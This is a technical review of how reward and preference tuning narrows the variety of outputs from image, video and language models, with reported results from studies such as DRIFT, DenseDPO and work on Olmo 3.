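None of the studies below measured how large each part is. Mao and colleagues tested language reward models by replacing the prompts with unrelated ones and checking whether the reward gaps survived, and the same test would work here. If the prompt-independent part dominates, then by the log-odds identity, tuning should usually make images more alike both within a single prompt and between two similar prompts.

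### Variety with and without a KL penalty

Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its extensions since mid-2025, and treat the preservation of variety as one of seven main lines of work. The experiments in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* show how large the loss can be. Liu, Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with GRPO on each score, with and without a KL penalty, and then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

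| Model | Distance between images for one prompt | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| HPSv2, no penalty | 0.39 | 0.07 | 33.8 |
| HPSv2, KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.09 | 35.7 |

The distances come from DreamSim, a model fitted to human judgements of visual similarity. Without the KL penalty, they fell by about 40% here and by 43 to 49% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across the two models and two scores, adding the penalty restored only 3 to 10% of the lost distance. The penalty's weight was 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that at this weight even a small difference in reward almost eliminates the lower-scoring output, so the penalty could hardly have preserved much variety.

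Recall here is the share of the original model's images that lie close to images from the tuned model. The very low figures reflect both a loss of variety and a change of style. Even CADS, a sampling method that disturbs the prompt signal to make images more varied, lowers recall to 0.70.

The Vendi score is harder to interpret. It cannot exceed 40 for 40 images, but the original model scored 72.7, so the calculation must pool images from several prompts. This makes it closer to $H(Y)$ than to within-prompt entropy. The pooled score halved when the model was tuned on PickScore without the penalty. Under the split Jalali and colleagues use, the images would carry more information about their prompts than before only if the within-prompt score fell by more than half. Liu, Li and colleagues do not report that score.

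A larger test with 200 prompts suggests that the prompts mattered less after tuning. The original model scored 81.2, up from 72.7 with 40 prompts, while the model tuned on PickScore without the penalty scored 36.8, almost the same as before. With HPSv2 the score was 31.7, slightly lower than with 40 prompts. The extra prompts seem to have added little variety to the tuned models' images, as one would expect if those models drew different subjects in much the same way. But this evidence is weak, because the two sets of prompts may differ in other respects.

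A better measurement from the same images would be the average distance between images from different prompts minus the average distance between images from the same prompt, which would show whether the outputs for different prompts moved closer together. Liu, Li and colleagues report only the distance within prompts, so their study shows a loss of variety but does not test the part of the claim about sensitivity.

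The paper's own method, DRIFT, generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together. This leaves out extreme examples that could pull the model sharply toward one kind of image. DRIFT also rewards each image for differing from others in its group. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, it raised the distance between images for one prompt to 0.47, a third of the way back to the original model's level, and reached a higher reward than GRPO.

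The added reward changes which model is optimal, although the paper presents a proof that it does not. By the paper's own formula, the bonus over a whole sampling path equals the variety of the finished image, discounted by a constant, so it breaks ties in favour of unusual images. The usual proof requires the bonus to be zero at the end of the path. Changing the optimum is not a flaw in the method, because the original optimum causes the collapse.

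The last part of DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the earliest sampling steps, while still basing the reward on the original prompt. The model therefore learns to produce suitable images even when its input changes slightly. Liu, Li and colleagues report 3 to 15% more variety at equal reward. This training might make the model less sensitive to paraphrases, but "left of" and "right of" may have similar embeddings, so it could also make the model less sensitive to differences that matter. They did not test either effect.

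### Rewarding rare images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the collapse by dividing the images for one prompt into visual types, such as a face seen from the front or from the side. If type $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, training on reward alone changes the shares at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

The logarithm of the ratio between two types' shares then changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. A type with a slightly higher reward than the others keeps gaining share until it is the only one left. Types with equal rewards keep the same ratio, whereas in the model of Sinha and colleagues, the more common of two equally good outcomes grows relative to the other.

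Their method groups the images for a prompt by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images for the prompt and $n_k$ is the number in that image's group. If 16 of 20 faces look straight ahead and 4 look sideways, the square root is 1.12 for each image in the first group and 2.24 for each image in the second.

They also replace the usual KL penalty with one on the plain squared distance from the original model's prediction, applied only during the first four sampling steps. In their measurements, the first third of the sampling steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in finished images, yet the KL penalty is weakest there, as the formula in the previous section implies.

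With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method produced 19% more variety than Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, at almost the same PickScore. On the image model FLUX.1-dev, the gain was 14%. The paper gives no variety figures for the untuned models. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested the method with PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it recovered about 23% of the distance that GRPO had lost. With HPSv2, it slightly increased the distance within prompts but lowered the pooled Vendi score below GRPO's.

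Liu, Huang and colleagues did not compare outputs for different prompts either. They found that the CLIP score was 1 to 2% higher than with Flow-GRPO, so the extra variety did not reduce average prompt fit. Their early penalty might still limit what a model can learn about position, because Bhatnagar found that most of the improvement in position comes from the first 8 of 40 steps. The two scores they used, PickScore and HPSv3, would not show this problem if position has little effect on them.

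### Entropy that stays constant while the images converge

Researchers often counter the loss of variety in language models by rewarding the entropy of each step. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* why this does not work for flow models, where fixed noise keeps that entropy constant. In their experiments, the images grew more alike even though the entropy of each step did not change.

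They propose *perceptual entropy* instead. At each step the sampler adds noise to a predicted mean $\mu$ to get the next noisy image $x_{\text{next}}$. They decode both into pixels, pass both through an image encoder, and measure how far the noise has moved the encoder's features. If $\phi$ stands for the decoding and encoding together, then up to a constant

$$H_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{next}})-\phi(\mu)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right].$$

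This quantity is closer to a scaled variance than to an entropy in the usual sense. If $\phi$ were linear, it would be as constant as the policy entropy. It can fall during tuning only because the encoder is less sensitive to the same noise around the images the model now produces. It also covers one step at a time, so it could stay high while the finished images converge, though in practice it fell as the reward rose.

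Tan and colleagues use it in two additions to the reward. Perc-EC adds the perceptual entropy of each image's sampling path, weighted by $\lambda$. Perc-VC also subtracts the size of the noise, so that a large random draw alone doesn't increase a path's reward. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with 37,523 prompts and tested it on 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The two Vendi columns use features from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, and from CLIP. The last three rows use PickScore's own encoder for $\phi$.

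| Model | PickScore | CLIP score | Vendi, DINO | Vendi, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.226 | 0.388 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.396 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.396 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Flow-GRPO, policy entropy reward | 0.240 | 0.398 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| Perc-VC, $\lambda=0.03$ | 0.246 | 0.408 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-EC, $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.240 | 0.412 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
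| Perc-EC, $\lambda=0.10$ | 0.235 | 0.401 | 6.41 | 6.73 |

Rewarding the policy entropy had almost no effect on variety. The KL penalty recovered about a third of the lost variety, as measured with DINO, but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Perc-VC at the lower weight recovered as much variety as the KL penalty and reached a higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO. At $\lambda=0.10$, Perc-EC made the images more varied than the original model's while keeping about half of the PickScore gain. The very large rise in the last column may partly reflect the choice of encoder, because PickScore's encoder is a version of CLIP.

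In a blind comparison, 20 participants made 100 judgements between sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO. They found Perc-EC more diverse in 82% of cases and preferred it overall in 64%. They were nearly evenly divided on quality, with 38% for Perc-EC and 43% for Flow-GRPO.

The table also gives some evidence that losing variety and following the prompt are not closely linked. Flow-GRPO raised the CLIP score by 0.008 while nearly halving the DINO Vendi score. Perc-EC at $\lambda=0.05$ raised the CLIP score three times as much and lost far less variety. But as with guidance, the CLIP score is not a minimal-pair test.

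Tan and colleagues came closest to testing wanted sensitivity in a separate run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which used the GenEval reward from the previous section. Adding Perc-EC raised the overall score from 0.95 to 0.97 and the position score from 0.99 to 1.00, so rewarding perceptual entropy did not stop the model from distinguishing left from right. They report only accuracy for this run, so it is unclear whether the images were also more varied. For the models tuned on PickScore, they measured variety among images from the same prompt but not the distance between images from different prompts.

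### Z-Image and its faster version

Some developers acknowledge the loss of variety when they release a model. On the model card for *Z-Image*, an open image model from Alibaba's Tongyi-MAI, the developers compare it with Z-Image-Turbo, its faster version. They rate Turbo's visual quality as very high and its diversity as low, and rate the original as high on both. They write that the original's images vary more in several ways, including composition, faces and lighting.

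Preference tuning may not explain the whole difference, because Turbo was also distilled, meaning it was trained to reproduce in 8 steps what Z-Image does in 28 to 50. The technical report, *Z-Image* (2025), describes combining distillation with reinforcement learning and using the distillation objective to limit how far the reward shifts the model. Comparing the two released models therefore cannot separate the effects of preference tuning and distillation.

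Another model family helps to separate them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFi-Image*, distilled their three models without reinforcement learning, and separately applied reinforcement learning to the largest without distillation. They give scores on OneIG, a benchmark whose diversity score compares images generated from the same prompt:

| Change | Diversity, Chinese prompts | Diversity, English prompts |
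|---|---|---|
| Z-Image to Turbo: distillation and reinforcement learning | 0.243 → 0.134 | 0.194 → 0.139 |
| SeFi-Image 5B: distillation only | 0.201 → 0.160 | 0.197 → 0.158 |
| SeFi-Image 2B: distillation only | 0.228 → 0.171 | 0.215 → 0.162 |
| SeFi-Image 1B: distillation only | 0.221 → 0.215 | 0.212 → 0.203 |
| SeFi-Image 5B: reinforcement learning only | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.197 → 0.207 |

Distillation alone reduced diversity by about 20% in the largest model and 25% in the middle one. Turbo's 28% loss on English prompts is not much larger, so distillation could explain most of it. A larger share of the 45% loss on Chinese prompts could come from the reward. The two teams used different versions of distillation, so this comparison is only rough.

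Turbo's images were less varied than Z-Image's and, on average, matched their prompts slightly less well. Turbo scored 0.840 for prompt alignment in English, compared with 0.881 for Z-Image, and 0.782 in Chinese, compared with 0.793. Neither the model card nor these benchmark scores compare the images for two similar prompts.

### A model that became slightly more varied

Reward tuning does not always reduce variety, as the last row of the table shows. After reinforcement learning, the diversity of the 5B model rose by 6% on Chinese prompts and 5% on English ones. Alignment fell slightly, from 0.811 to 0.806 and from 0.870 to 0.865 respectively.

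Feng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, with 12 images for each of 400 prompts in every round. To avoid rewarding images that look attractive but do not match the prompt, they labelled each prompt with the abilities it tests, such as spatial composition or text rendering, and scored its images on those abilities. They also discarded any prompt whose images all received similar scores, so tiny differences in reward could not drive large updates as they can in GRPO. Either choice could have helped to preserve variety, but they did not test the two separately.

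The changes are small, and Feng and colleagues report one tuned model, with no estimate of how much the scores would vary between training runs. The safest conclusion is that variety did not fall noticeably. A real increase would also fit the theory, since entropy can rise when tuning rewards images that the original model rarely produces.

The main reported benefits are better text rendering and prompt following. Text rendering clearly improved, but the evidence on prompt following is mixed, because the GenEval score rose slightly while the score on another prompt-following benchmark and the two alignment scores fell slightly.

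They did not measure the distance between outputs for different prompts, but text rendering gives partial evidence about it. An image with the right word for one prompt has the wrong word for a prompt that requests a different one, just as an image that fits "left of" does not fit "right of". Word accuracy on a text-rendering benchmark rose from 87.8% to 89.5%, which suggests that the model responded slightly more strongly to the requested words, while its images for a single prompt had become no less varied.

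## Video models that learn to hold still

A video clip has to match its prompt in motion as well as appearance. Some preference-tuned video models produce sharper clips that score higher for matching the prompt, but almost nothing in them moves. If all the clips are still, their motion varies less and no longer depends on whether the prompt asks for a man running or standing.

### Clean still clips against flawed moving ones

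Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, trace the problem to the way developers collect comparisons. Developers usually generate the two clips for a prompt from unrelated noise, so the clips can differ greatly in layout and motion. Current models are good at slow clips, but their fast ones often contain distorted limbs or flicker. Given a clean clip of a dancer who barely moves and a clip of one who moves as requested but has deformed legs, annotators often choose the clean one. The label records the choice but not the reason, so DPO raises the probability of whatever the chosen clips have in common, including stillness.

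People do not seem to like stillness for its own sake. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed 25 raters pairs of clips made from the same frames, one with its original motion and the other made jerky by repeating every second frame. The raters chose the original in 96% of votes. People choose motion when both clips look equally clean, so the bias in the training pairs comes from the flaws that accompany motion in the model's own output.

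Wu and colleagues measured the effect on 128 prompts that need difficult motion (VideoJAM-bench) and 419 prompts about energetic human actions (MotionBench). Their main measure of movement is *Dynamic Degree*, the percentage of clips that the video benchmark VBench classes as dynamic. VBench estimates optical flow, the distance each part of the picture travels between frames, and classes a clip as dynamic if the fastest 5% of pixels exceed a threshold. The calculation does not use the prompt, so camera movement can count as much as a person running.

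| Model | Text alignment, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic Degree, VideoJAM-bench | Text alignment, MotionBench | Dynamic Degree, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.770 | 84.16 | 0.261 | 83.69 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 80.25 | 0.355 | 72.55 |
| Pairs with shared motion | 0.843 | 84.69 | 0.347 | 79.95 |
| Shared motion, a label for each second | 0.863 | 85.38 | 0.359 | 84.73 |

The text-alignment scores come from VisionReward, a learned scorer for video. Ordinary DPO raised these scores on both sets but reduced motion, even though the prompts ask for it. On VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward's score for movement fell from 0.680 to 0.535, a steeper drop than in Dynamic Degree. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the same loss of motion in other video models.

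### Pairs that share one motion

The remedy starts from a real video $x$. Wu and colleagues blend it with two different samples of noise,

$$x_n^0=(1-\eta)x+\eta\epsilon^0,\qquad x_n^1=(1-\eta)x+\eta\epsilon^1,$$

with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and let the model remove the noise from each. The earliest sampling steps set the overall motion of a clip, much as they set the layout of an image. Because the model starts partway through, both clips keep the motion of the real video and differ mainly in detail. Any reward for stillness then cancels when an annotator compares them.

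This change preserved most of the motion, but visual quality and text alignment were lower than with ordinary DPO because such similar pairs provide less varied training data. Wu and colleagues therefore asked for a separate label for each second of a five-second clip. One clip may have better hands in the first second but a worse face in the fourth, and in over 60% of pairs the preferred clip differed between seconds. The clips can be compared second by second because they share the same motion, so the same moment in both shows the same stage of the action. The training loss sums the terms for all the one-second segments.

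With both changes, the model kept its original level of motion and matched ordinary DPO on the other measures. It needed 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, though the more detailed labels took a similar amount of annotators' time. In a direct comparison, human raters saw much more motion in its clips than in ordinary DPO's and rated the two about equally in other respects.

Short segments also help automatic judges. OpenAI's o3 matched human judgements on only 53% of clips when it judged them whole, but on 71% when it judged each second and took the majority verdict. Training on o3's labels gave nearly the same motion score as training on human labels (0.672 against 0.680), but with 5.5 times as many videos.

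### A reward model that favours stillness

Other developers train a reward model first and then tune the video model on its scores. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) presents a reward model trained on 182,000 human annotations. The paper calls it VideoReward, but many later papers call it VideoAlign. It scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. According to the model card, motion quality includes the amount of movement as well as its stability and naturalness. The paper warns that the reward model may keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in video quality.

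*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) shows how badly reward tuning can affect motion. Choi, Guo and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video model. In their method, the model generates eight clips for each prompt, and reward models score them. The method then blends each clip with fresh noise and trains the model to predict the velocity that leads back to the clip if it scored above the group's average, or to avoid that velocity if it scored below. DiffusionNFT, which was used for SeFi-Image, is a special case of this method. The standard video runs include no penalty for departing from the original model.

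| Model | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, without guidance | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| Before tuning, with guidance | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| Tuned on VideoAlign alone | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| HPSv3 in place of VideoAlign's visual-quality score | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a motion reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The tuned models ran without guidance. The Dynamic Degree scores are all multiples of 1/72, so a score of 2.78 probably means two of 72 clips moved. Motion was this low even though the reward included a motion-quality score.

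With VideoAlign alone, the overall score also fell, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong. With HPSv3, a newer version of the image scorer HPSv2, the overall score was four points above its starting value, even though almost every clip was motionless. Judging by Choi and colleagues' figures, VBench's quality group makes up four fifths of the overall score. Four of the seven measures in that group (subject consistency, background consistency, lack of flicker and smoothness) are higher when successive frames are alike, so a frozen clip does very well on them.

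The motion reward that Choi and colleagues added is

$$R=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},1\right),$$

where $m_k$ is the average speed of the fastest 5% of pixels in one of eight pairs of neighbouring frames, and $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the resolution. For this model it is about 11 pixels per frame. The reward stops rising above the threshold, so faster motion earns nothing extra. VBench decides whether a clip is dynamic in nearly the same way, so a Dynamic Degree of 75 partly reflects training on the test itself. It is still unlikely that the model merely learned to shake the picture, because VBench's score for image quality rose from 54.75 to 72.02.

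The training method matters as well as the reward. Choi and colleagues also tuned SkyReels, which animates a given first frame, using a version of the motion reward that falls again when movement becomes too fast. Their method raised Dynamic Degree from 64.63 to 72.36. With the same rewards, DiffusionNFT lowered it to 47.56 and another method, RAM, to 51.22. *SHIFT* (2026) addresses the same loss of motion in image-conditioned models with rewards based on optical flow and the paths of tracked points, and reports better motion without worsening appearance.

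### Editing that freezes the source

A video editing model is conditioned on a source video as well as an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking woman's coat, she should keep walking. Li and colleagues tested whether common rewards can detect lost motion. From each edited clip they made three worse versions of the same length: one that repeats every second frame, one that repeats every fourth frame, and one that shows the first frame throughout. They counted how often one of these three got the highest score.

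| Reward | One of the three worse clips scored highest |
|---|---|
| Composite of automatic measures | 97% |
| Composite without temporal consistency | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment only | 22% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward | 0% |

A random choice would pick a worse clip 75% of the time, since three of the four clips are worse. VideoScore and VideoReward as a whole are therefore close to chance on this test, while the motion-quality score is strongly biased toward stillness. It averaged −0.65 for the original clips and −0.13 for the frozen ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, since the people whose judgements trained the model would mostly have seen motion together with flaws. The bias may also help explain why VideoAlign's motion-quality score did not preserve motion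 in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

Li and colleagues then tuned the editing model UniVideo on the composite, which combines measures of instruction following, source preservation and consistency between frames. This is reward tuning but not preference tuning. Motion fell by 28% overall and by 61% on the clips that had real motion to begin with, while CLIP-T, a measure of how well the frames match the text, rose by 0.05. The 61% figure probably comes from very few videos, because Li and colleagues report that their own reward beat the composite on every clip in this subset with $p=0.016$ on a one-sided sign test, the value for six successes out of six.

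The result also depends on the model. On a second system, CogVideoX-2b, the composite increased motion by 19%. VideoScore, which was trained on human ratings, reduced motion on both systems, by 21% on UniVideo and 42% on CogVideoX-2b.

To build a better reward, Li and colleagues first checked what their existing reward model could detect. A simple classifier using the model's internal features was 96% accurate at telling original clips from frozen ones, but only 53% accurate at telling them from clips with every second frame repeated, which is about as good as guessing. They therefore added the differences between neighbouring frames, $\Delta_t=\tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$, to the model's input.

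The new reward model is trained on pairs in which the original clip is preferred to an altered copy. Some copies are slowed or frozen. In others, every frame is randomly shifted and rotated, so that the model cannot succeed by favouring any kind of movement. Without these shaken copies in training, the model recognised them only 53% of the time. A further training term keeps the model's scores on ordinary edits close to those of the earlier reward model. Without that term, the correlation between its scores and human quality ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

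Tuning on this reward raised motion by only 1% on UniVideo's genuine-motion clips and by 9% on CogVideoX-2b. On UniVideo, however, it did not improve text alignment, measured by CLIP-T, whereas the composite had.

### Whether motion still depends on the words

A very low Dynamic Degree limits how much the prompt can affect whether a clip moves, which is one part of input sensitivity, although the metric does not measure input sensitivity directly. Suppose half of a set of prompts ask for movement and half for stillness. If 2.78% of all the clips move, then at most 5.56% of the clips from the movement prompts can move, so the share of moving clips can differ between the two halves by at most 5.56 percentage points. At the original model's 54.17%, it could differ by almost 92 points.

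A model that freezes every clip could still produce different outputs for different prompts. Its clip for "a man runs" may show him in mid-stride, and its clip for "a man stands" may show him upright, so a viewer could tell the prompts apart every time. Total variation between the two sets of clips would then be 1, even though tuning had removed the difference that the words describe. Text alignment can improve in the same way while motion disappears. In Li and colleagues' tests, CLIP-T hardly changed when they slowed or froze a clip. VideoReward's text-alignment score fell from −0.17 to −0.76, so it is a better check for this failure.

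A motion reward does not necessarily restore the lost sensitivity. Choi and colleagues' version does not depend on the prompt, so by the log-odds identity it cannot increase the effect of a motion word on the log-odds of movement. Suppose that before tuning, the man moves in 80% of clips for "runs" and 30% for "stands". A reward for stillness that lowers the log-odds of movement by 5 under both prompts changes these shares to 2.6% and 0.3%. A reward for movement that raises the original log-odds by 5 changes them to 99.8% and 98.5%, which is too strong because the man now moves in nearly every clip for "stands" as well. The motion reward helps most when it exactly cancels the bias toward stillness.

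Choi and colleagues report mixed scores for individual skills. After tuning with the motion reward, Wan showed the requested human action in 95% of its clips, up from 79%, although guidance alone had already raised this to 96%. On SkyReels, the score for following camera-movement instructions fell from 31.32 to 30.93, while the share of moving clips rose by almost eight percentage points.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) gives a wider comparison on the same Wan model, using the later VBench-2.0 benchmark. Its own method uses a vision-language model to answer questions about whether a clip matches its prompt, obeys physics and looks right, then passes the gradient of the answers back through the last four sampling steps. In the table, Diversity measures how much samples differ, "changes over time" tests whether something changes as the prompt describes, and "camera motion" tests whether the camera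 moves as requested.

| Reward | Diversity | Changes over time | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58.6 | 37.00 | 20.68 |
| PickScore | 29.5 | 39.19 | 22.84 |
| VideoAlign | 52.4 | 41.76 | 23.15 |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | 64.4 | 42.86 | 24.69 |

PickScore halved the variety of the clips, but the two scores for following words about change and movement rose by about two points. With *Diffusion-DRF*, variety and both scores rose, so variety and this desirable kind of sensitivity can increase together. The gains in camera motion are small, though. The camera-motion scores match whole numbers of clips out of 324, which would make VideoAlign's gain eight clips.

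The VideoAlign result may not conflict with the nearly frozen clips that Choi and colleagues obtained, because *Diffusion-DRF* reports only the best checkpoint for each reward. For VideoAlign, that checkpoint came after 500 steps, and longer training made the model worse. *Diffusion-DRF* does not report Dynamic Degree for these models, and Choi and colleagues do not report action or camera scores for their two nearly frozen ones. Checking whether the results conflict would require scores for both movement and motion words from the same model as it loses motion.

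None of these studies tests minimal pairs such as "a man runs" and "a man stands". Such a test would generate several clips for each prompt before and after tuning, using the same starting noises for both prompts. It would measure the man's movement separately from the camera's, and compare the difference between prompts with the variation among clips for the same prompt. Similar pairs could test camera instructions such as "pan left" and "pan right", where a model can produce the same amount of motion for both prompts without following the requested direction.

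A reward that does depend on motion words can cause the opposite problem. *EasyTune* (2026) describes this in models that generate human body movements from text. Given a prompt for a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it back down, a model tuned too long for agreement with the text may make the person lift the foot repeatedly. Given "squats down, then stands up and moves forward", it may omit the standing up and make the person squat while moving forward. *EasyTune* recommends a KL penalty and stopping soon after the reward levels off.

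## How far tuning narrows a language model's answers

Some developers of open language models publish a copy of the model after each stage of tuning, so researchers can see where variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compare these copies for the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Much of the loss happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, before preference tuning starts.

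### Stage by stage

Three lines of models descend from the same base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its training starts with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic checks. The Instruct line answers directly and goes through the same three stages with examples from more sources. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO.

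Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They removed any written reasoning and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
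| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The second row leaves out a step, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. Diversity therefore fell by 62 points during Think's SFT, rose by 24 during Instruct's SFT on the broader examples, and fell again under DPO. This fits the earlier finding that supervised tuning moves a model's diversity toward that of its training data. DPO may have reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think simply because Instruct had more to begin with. The two models also trained on different preference pairs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

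The loss of diversity varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, the RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Think line lost the most diversity on questions about contested values (78%) and common misconceptions (79%).

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety even though they were trained without a KL penalty, whereas removing the penalty from Flow-GRPO made its images far more alike. But the RL-Zero models improved much less than the final Think model. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

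Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly to check whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but the answers did not regain their variety. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights, not the format of the reply.

All these figures compare answers to the same prompt. They are strong evidence of lower within-prompt entropy, but they do not show whether the answers to two similar prompts moved closer together or further apart.

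### How many words could come next

Embedding distances measure differences between finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the choices along the way. Their *branching factor* is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y\mid c)}{N}\right),$$

where $H(Y\mid c)$ is the entropy of the whole output for prompt $c$, in natural units (nats), and $N$ is its length in tokens. A model that chose among $B$ equally likely tokens at every step would have the same entropy, and could produce $B^N$ equally likely texts.

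The estimates of $B$ come from 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1. At each step, the sampler kept only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reached 90%. A step where one token has a 91% probability therefore counts as having no alternatives.

In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor was usually two to five times lower after tuning. The difference was largest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a factor of 12 corresponds to about 249,000 equally likely openings, and a factor of 1.2 to about 2.5.

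The stage that narrowed answers most again varied. In the earlier OLMo 2 family, SFT lowered the branching factor on story writing by 42% in the 7B model, and DPO lowered it by 21%. In the 13B model, SFT lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In a separate set of models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, then reduced it to 2.17. SFT therefore accounted for about 90% of the total fall. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs reduced the branching factor less.

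Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly directs a model toward narrow continuations that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write replies, with a small tuned model supplying a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of the supplied words came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Some of the drop may come from having the tuned model take over at the most uncertain steps, but the result suggests that a few typical opening words can narrow much of what follows.

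Lower entropy also makes a model less sensitive to its sampling settings. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy on science questions fell from 78% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Tuning helped the 8B model less. The same change reduced accuracy by almost a third in the base version and by a fifth in the tuned one.

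### Different words, same meaning

Token-level, lexical and semantic variety can change in different directions. Suppose a prompt asks for an interesting food. Before tuning, a model names one of four foods with equal probability and always uses the same sentence for each. After tuning, it always names pizza but gives one of eight equally likely descriptions, which are longer than the original sentences.

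| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Foods | 4 | 1 |
| Possible sentences | 4 | 8 |
| Length in tokens | 5 | 20 |
| Semantic entropy (which food) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy of the whole text | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Average entropy per token | 0.40 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Branching factor | 1.32 | 1.11 |

The entropy of the text is the entropy of its meaning plus the entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. Here the entropy of the meaning falls from 2 bits to 0, while that of the wording rises from 0 to 3. A count of distinct sentences would therefore show more variety, while semantic entropy would show none. The branching factor falls even though total entropy rises, because the longer text spreads it over more tokens.

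The stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected changed in a similar way. From the base model to the final Think model, a lexical score that counts distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance, a semantic measure, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Some of the lexical rise may come from the base model repeating phrases within a story, as untuned models often do at low temperatures. In the Think line's RL stage, semantic diversity instead rose slightly on most tasks, and lexical diversity fell on nearly all.

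Yang and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the branching factor and the number of distinct word sequences. The correlation was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task and strongly negative for others. A claim that tuning lowers "diversity" in text is therefore unclear without a stated measure. The evidence of a reduction is strongest for token-level and semantic diversity, and mixed for lexical diversity.

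### More answers that work

A model can also produce varied answers that are mostly useless. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the variety of usable answers. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if their results always matched.

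Preference-tuned models produced less varied programs than models with only supervised tuning when variety was measured by embeddings alone, but more varied programs when the measure also accounted for validity. The increase was large for models tuned with reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO alone. Among the valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more often.

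These results are compatible. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Eight of the first model's programs work, and all eight do different things. The second model has 28 working programs, but they do only 14 different things. The second model produces more useful variety, although its working programs are more alike.

The main score in Shypula and colleagues is based on pairs of programs rather than a count of distinct working ones, and a working program counts as different from a broken one. If half of a model's programs fail and the other half are identical, just over half of the pairs count as different, even though the model has produced only one distinct working program.

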